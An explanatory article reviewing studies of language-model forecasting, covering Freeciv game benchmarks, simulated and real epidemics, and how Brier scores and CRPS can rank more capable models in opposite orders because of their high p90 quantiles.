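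Question format can still affect later models' answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared single probabilities with sets of five weighted estimates, using models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two formats gave similar results in one example, where GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number and gave five estimates from 0.5% to 5% that averaged 1.9%. But in a later experiment on problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Whether Jhang used or ignored the weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the error rose because asking for weights led the models to give worse estimates.

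## Simulated worlds and epidemics: when yes/no and distribution scores disagree

OpenEstimate compared several ways of asking for a distribution, but it had no yes/no questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) asked language models both kinds of question about the same events. The events happen in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, collect gold, develop technologies and fight each other. The researchers can run a game to the end as soon as the models have answered, and no model can have seen the outcome in its training data.

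### A game frozen at turn 60

The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and describe it in a report of about 300 lines, mostly tables. Models then forecast the state of the game every 30 turns from turn 90 to turn 270. In one game, a civilisation called the Komi had 19 cities at turn 60. A yes/no question asked whether they would have more than 25 at turn 240, and the matching numeric question asked how many they would have.

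The benchmark has 4,655 yes/no questions, graded with the Brier score, and 2,310 numeric ones. Models answer each numeric question with five quantiles from p10 to p90, and the researchers calculate the CRPS from these. They divide each CRPS by a fixed range, such as 40 for cities and 2,000 for gold, so that they can combine scores for different kinds of quantities. All the questions come from eleven games, so the outcomes are far from independent.

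Of nine models that Lee and colleagues compared closely, GPT-5.1 had the best average Brier score (0.220) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst (0.313). On numeric questions, o3 was best (0.283) and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst (0.590). All nine models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so poor reading of the reports doesn't explain the errors.

Even the better yes/no scores were sometimes poor. The nine models averaged 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Their average numeric score rose from 0.134 for turn 90 to 0.639 for turn 270. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the fixed range would score at most 0.333 whenever the outcome fell inside that range. Either many outcomes fell outside the ranges, or some of the models' quantiles were far too high.

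In a small pilot, ten people answered 24 of the numeric questions by dividing their probability among five bins. Their combined forecast scored 0.154, about the same as spreading the probability evenly across the bins (0.152). The bins kept people from making an error like a model's p90 of 100,000 gold, so comparing these people with the models would partly measure the difference in format.

### Capability and accuracy in the two formats

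In a May 2026 paper, Merrill and the same two colleagues tested whether more capable models forecast the game better. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, and calculated its rank correlation with forecasting accuracy. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

The correlation was +0.45 across 27 models on yes/no questions. Across 28 models on numeric questions, it was +0.67 for turn 90 but −0.42 for turn 270. Someone choosing a model for long-range forecasts would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two formats.

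The yes/no and numeric questions weren't identical, so Merrill and colleagues also derived yes/no forecasts from the models' quantiles. They did this for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, the four quantities that often fell during a game. For each quantity and turn, they set the threshold at the median of the 55 actual outcomes (apparently five civilisations in each of the eleven games). They then interpolated linearly between a model's quantiles to get its implied probability that the outcome would exceed the threshold. The resulting Brier scores had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, while the CRPS of the same forecasts had one of −0.51. The scoring must have produced this reversal, because the models' answers were the same.

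These thresholds favoured models that could tell strong civilisations from weak ones. Every civilisation faced the same threshold, so a model could do well by recognising that one with 19 cities would probably stay above the median and one with no cities below it, without knowing how far above or below. The thresholds also depended on the outcomes, so nobody could have written these questions in advance.

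Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts of measles cases 16 weeks ahead at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models tended to have better Brier scores at all nine (correlations from +0.28 to +0.55) but worse CRPS (−0.40). Merrill and colleagues conclude that the reversal doesn't depend on the threshold, although they tested only thresholds within the usual range of outcomes.

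That can't be true of every threshold, because CRPS is the Brier score added up over all of them. The more capable models must have done worse somewhere, most likely at thresholds above the highest one tested. A yes/no question about such a threshold would barely show the problem. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of more than a million cases gets a Brier penalty of only 0.01 on that question when the outcome is a few hundred. But she also gave at least a 10% chance of exceeding each lower threshold, so CRPS adds at least 0.01 for nearly every number up to a million, for a total penalty of about 10,000 cases.

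### How p90 drives the reversal

Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately and found that most of the change came from the top of the distribution. For the four quantities that often fell, the correlation between capability and accuracy at p90 went from +0.78 for turn 90 to −0.57 for turn 270. At p10 it hardly changed. More capable models responded to rapid growth by raising their p90s to allow for more of it, but the growth often ended.

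The Komi's treasury shows how large the effect can be. It rose from 190 gold at turn 50 to 261 at turn 60. By turn 270, it would reach about 1,750 if it kept gaining 71 gold every ten turns, but about 205,000 if it kept growing by 37% every ten turns. In 91% of cases across the games, the treasury had fallen more than 40% below its peak by the forecast date.

In a smaller example of how the two scores can disagree, two forecasters predict the size of a treasury that turns out to hold 600 gold. The cautious one expects little growth, while the trend follower expects more and thinks much more is possible.

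| | Cautious: forecast | Cautious: score | Trend follower: forecast | Trend follower: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p10, pinball loss | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| p25, pinball loss | 200 | 100 | 300 | 75 |
| p50, pinball loss | 400 | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| p75, pinball loss | 700 | 25 | 1,200 | 150 |
| p90, pinball loss | 1,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 340 |
| Approximate CRPS (twice the average loss) | | 126 | | 246 |
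| "Above 500?" (yes), Brier score | 42% | 0.340 | 58% | 0.174 |

Lower is better for every score. The trend follower's median is exactly right, and she does better on the yes/no question, but her CRPS is almost twice as high. More than half of her total loss comes from p90. If her p90 had been 4 million instead of 4,000, her Brier score would still have been 0.174, but her CRPS would have been about 160,000.

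A high p90 can also improve a forecaster's score. If the treasury had reached 5,000, the trend follower's CRPS would have been 3,046 and the cautious forecaster's 4,326. The trend follower does better by 1,280 in that case and worse by 120 when the treasury is 600. If these were the only two possible outcomes, she would have the better average as long as the treasury reached 5,000 more than about 9% of the time.

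The more capable models gave wider distributions than the others, and their p90s had better coverage, so they weren't more overprecise. For turn 270, 61% of outcomes fell below the models' p90s on average, when 90% should have, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. This is consistent with the better coverage that Qin and Andriushchenko found in newer models. Coverage treats a p90 of 4,000 and one of 4 million the same if the outcome falls below both, so it can improve while the pinball loss gets worse.

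The lower quantiles were also miscalibrated, but this didn't depend much on capability. Lee and colleagues report that in forecasts for turns 240 and 270, about half of treasuries fell below the models' 10th percentiles, five times as many as should have.

### Simulated epidemics and a linear control

Many things change at once in a strategy game, so Merrill and colleagues tested the explanation on 50 simulated epidemics. They used the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infections grow roughly exponentially at first. Between days 70 and 149, an intervention cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models saw the first 60 days as a list of numbers, with no indication that the numbers described a disease, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and CRPS accuracy was −0.62 (95% interval −0.83 to −0.26).

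In a control experiment, the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop, and the correlation was +0.61 (+0.30 to +0.82). An appendix gives +0.52 for what seems to be the same test, and the result is described elsewhere as null, so the exact correlation is unclear. But a further test, with a permanent drop, gave +0.70. A sudden drop therefore isn't enough to cause the reversal, which also requires earlier growth that would lead to enormous numbers if the models extended it. In a simulated epidemic with typical settings, infections first grow by about 22% a day, and 210 more days at that rate would multiply them by about 10¹⁸.

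Merrill and colleagues also compared models within one family, Llama 3.1, to separate the effects of size and training. They tested a smaller model (70B) and a larger one (405B), each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. The models continued each list of numbers ten times instead of giving quantiles. The table shows their CRPS for 210 steps ahead, on 100 epidemics and 100 series with steady linear growth and no drop. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of scores.

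| Model | Epidemics: median | Epidemics: trimmed mean | Linear growth: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Greater model size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was worst. For the smaller model, further training hardly affected the typical forecast but made 41% of the scores at least ten times as high. For the larger model, that share was 63%. Both size and training made much less difference at 16 steps ahead.

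This experiment shows that the problem doesn't come from asking for five quantiles. But it had the instruct models continue bare lists of numbers, whereas they normally respond to requests. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to quantile questions, and they can't say which part of the further training was responsible.

### Measles, COVID-19, house prices, inflation and influenza

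Merrill and colleagues then gave models real data, again as unlabelled numbers. The correlations are between capability and CRPS accuracy.

| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles: 1,339 seasons in US states, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19: 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices: 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
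| Hyperinflation: 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Recent US influenza: 50 regional seasons | several | +0.14 | not given (p = 0.50) |

For measles, as in the game, the more capable models were better at short range, with a correlation of +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead. Influenza didn't show a reversal, which Merrill and colleagues attribute to its milder growth. They had named rapid growth followed by a break as the trigger for a reversal before they tested either disease. A second influenza test, on explosive epidemics from 1919 to 1951, gave +0.22, but with only seven models it was very unlikely to detect a reversal.

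Telling the models what the numbers were about had mixed effects. Giving them the country and starting date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. This may not reflect better judgment, because the models' training data describe how the pandemic went, and a more capable model may have memorized more of it. The test for measles is less open to this problem because the added sentence mentioned only a "communicable disease". The measles correlation rose from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

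Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. In a forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, giving a median about seven million times the eventual value.

### How reliable the correlations are

Each correlation is based on at most 30 models, and the interval for turn 270 of the game runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because Merrill and colleagues calculated it by resampling the models but not the questions. It doesn't account for the chance that a different set of eleven games would have given a different result. The house-price interval has the same problem, since all 19 cities went through the same national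 crash.

Some of the models are also closely related, and two of the three entries from the company Mistral are the same model. When Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the correlation for the game strengthened to −0.68. The measles correlation was less robust, shrinking to −0.20 and losing significance without the three Mistral entries, which forecast measles unusually well for their modest capability.

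The game result depends heavily on treasuries. At turn 270, the correlation was −0.46 for treasury and −0.36 for territory, but only −0.12 for population and −0.10 for cities. It was positive for number of technologies and overall score, which are not prone to sustained falls. Excluding treasury, the correlation for quantities that often fell was −0.26 (p = 0.18).

Low reasoning effort could have hurt the more capable models in the epidemic and real-data tests, where the researchers set most reasoning models to their lowest level. The available checks don't support this explanation. In the game, most reasoning models ran at their default settings, and among the eleven that reasoned, the correlation was −0.56 (p = 0.07). When three leading models each had more time to reason about 300 measles series, their scores at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed. But those prompts named the disease, and Merrill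 and colleagues haven't repeated the full measles test with more reasoning.

### Whether the reversal survives a log scale

As in the earlier example of a doubling outbreak, CRPS in ordinary units penalizes overestimates of growth more than underestimates, and the difference increases over time. Bosse and colleagues show that if two forecasters are wrong about a growth rate by the same amount ε in opposite directions, then after time t

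Error of the low forecast / error of the high forecast = e^(−εt)

If two forecasts get the weekly growth rate wrong by 0.1, one too high and one too low, then after 16 weeks the high forecast has five times the error of the low one. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) calculates CRPS on the logarithm of case numbers partly to reduce the influence of extreme forecasts during exponential growth.

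Merrill and colleagues didn't score their forecasts this way. For the Llama models, they took logarithms of the finished CRPS values, which makes the score improper. Whether the reversal would remain on a log scale depends on how far the high forecasts overshot. In the treasury example, the trend follower would score 0.286 and the cautious forecaster 0.298, which puts the trend follower slightly ahead. If her p90 were 4 million, she would score 0.563 and still lose, but by a factor of about two instead of more than a thousand.

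The measles reversal probably wouldn't hold if forecasts were scored on a log scale. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' p90s on average, so most forecasts were too low. The more capable models had higher p90s and did better at every threshold tested, and a log scale would give those thresholds more weight relative to extremely high ones. A few huge overestimates seem to have determined the ordinary CRPS results. Three models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models averaged about 400. A single forecast with a CRPS of 134 million would be enough to produce an average of 100,000 over 1,339 series. On a log scale, a single overestimate by a factor of a million would add at most about 0.01 to the average.

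When Bosse and colleagues compared scales for COVID-19 forecasts, they removed some badly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, because these had too much influence on the averages. They note that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. Someone who relies on a model needs to know that it occasionally predicts billions of cases, but this is a different fault from being worse on most forecasts.

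The house-price reversal would probably remain on a log scale, because house prices don't change by factors of thousands in three years and price indices for different cities are of broadly similar size.

The best evidence for the game comes from *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that also uses Freeciv. The researchers tested eleven models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning turned on. The models gave the same five quantiles, and the researchers took logarithms of treasury and population before scoring. More capable models did better in both formats. The rank correlation between forecasting performance and a general index of AI capability, calculated from the published scores, is about +0.84 for numerical forecasts and +0.76 for event forecasts.

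This suggests that the reversal in the game may depend on the models tested or the scoring scale, but it doesn't test this directly. Li and colleagues modified the game, gave models more information about its history, and limited how much a very bad set of forecasts could lower a model's score. Any of these changes could have removed the reversal. Rescoring the original forecasts on a log scale would separate the effect of the scale from the other differences.

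### Whether a high p90 is a mistake

A p90 should be higher than the outcome nine times out of ten, so a p90 well above the outcome in a calm year isn't by itself a mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains why judging forecasts only on cases chosen for their outcomes is misleading. Selecting cases this way can make a proper scoring rule improper, because it rewards forecasters who always predict the kind of outcome the researcher chose.

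Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, house-price and hyperinflation data because the growth trends had already broken. In the simulated epidemics, every series had an intervention within 90 days of the forecast. In such a test, the trend follower in the treasury example would lose 120 every time and could never gain 1,280. These results show that the more capable models allowed for more growth, but they don't show that this was too much. The test would be fair if researchers chose cases by how fast they were growing on the forecast date, regardless of what happened later.

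The researchers didn't test series in which exponential growth continues, because they thought this wouldn't help identify the cause of the reversal. But such a test would help show whether the high p90s were mistakes. If growth continued in a known share of the simulated series, the researchers could calculate the correct p90 and compare the models' answers with it.

Quantiles can also make a small difference in belief look large. Suppose a series will end at around 1,000 if its growth breaks and at a billion if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks there is a 9% chance of continued growth gives a p90 of around 1,000, and one who thinks the chance is 11% gives a p90 of a billion. Their answers to a yes/no question would differ by two percentage points. But if growth breaks, the second forecaster's CRPS will be millions of times higher, even though her belief was almost as reasonable as the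 first forecaster's.

The measles and game data are better evidence of real mistakes, because the researchers didn't choose them for their outcomes. Over many cases, the right p90 should score best on pinball loss, though chance could still matter, since one outbreak that kept growing could offset the losses from many high forecasts. But no outbreak in a US state could justify a p90 in the billions. A forecaster who knew that the numbers were measles cases would be plainly wrong to give one, while a model that saw only unlabelled numbers had less reason to rule it out. Forecasts improved when models were told that the numbers described a disease, which suggests that missing information caused part of the problem.

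For the game, researchers can check a p90 by restarting from the same turn many times with different random events. Lee and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against such reruns, and Li and colleagues have already made eight reruns from each of 92 points to estimate how well anyone could forecast. With enough reruns, researchers could compare a model's p90 for the Komi's treasury with the value that 90% of the reruns stayed below. If growth continued in more than 10% of them, a high p90 would be a good forecast even if the original game ended with an empty treasury.
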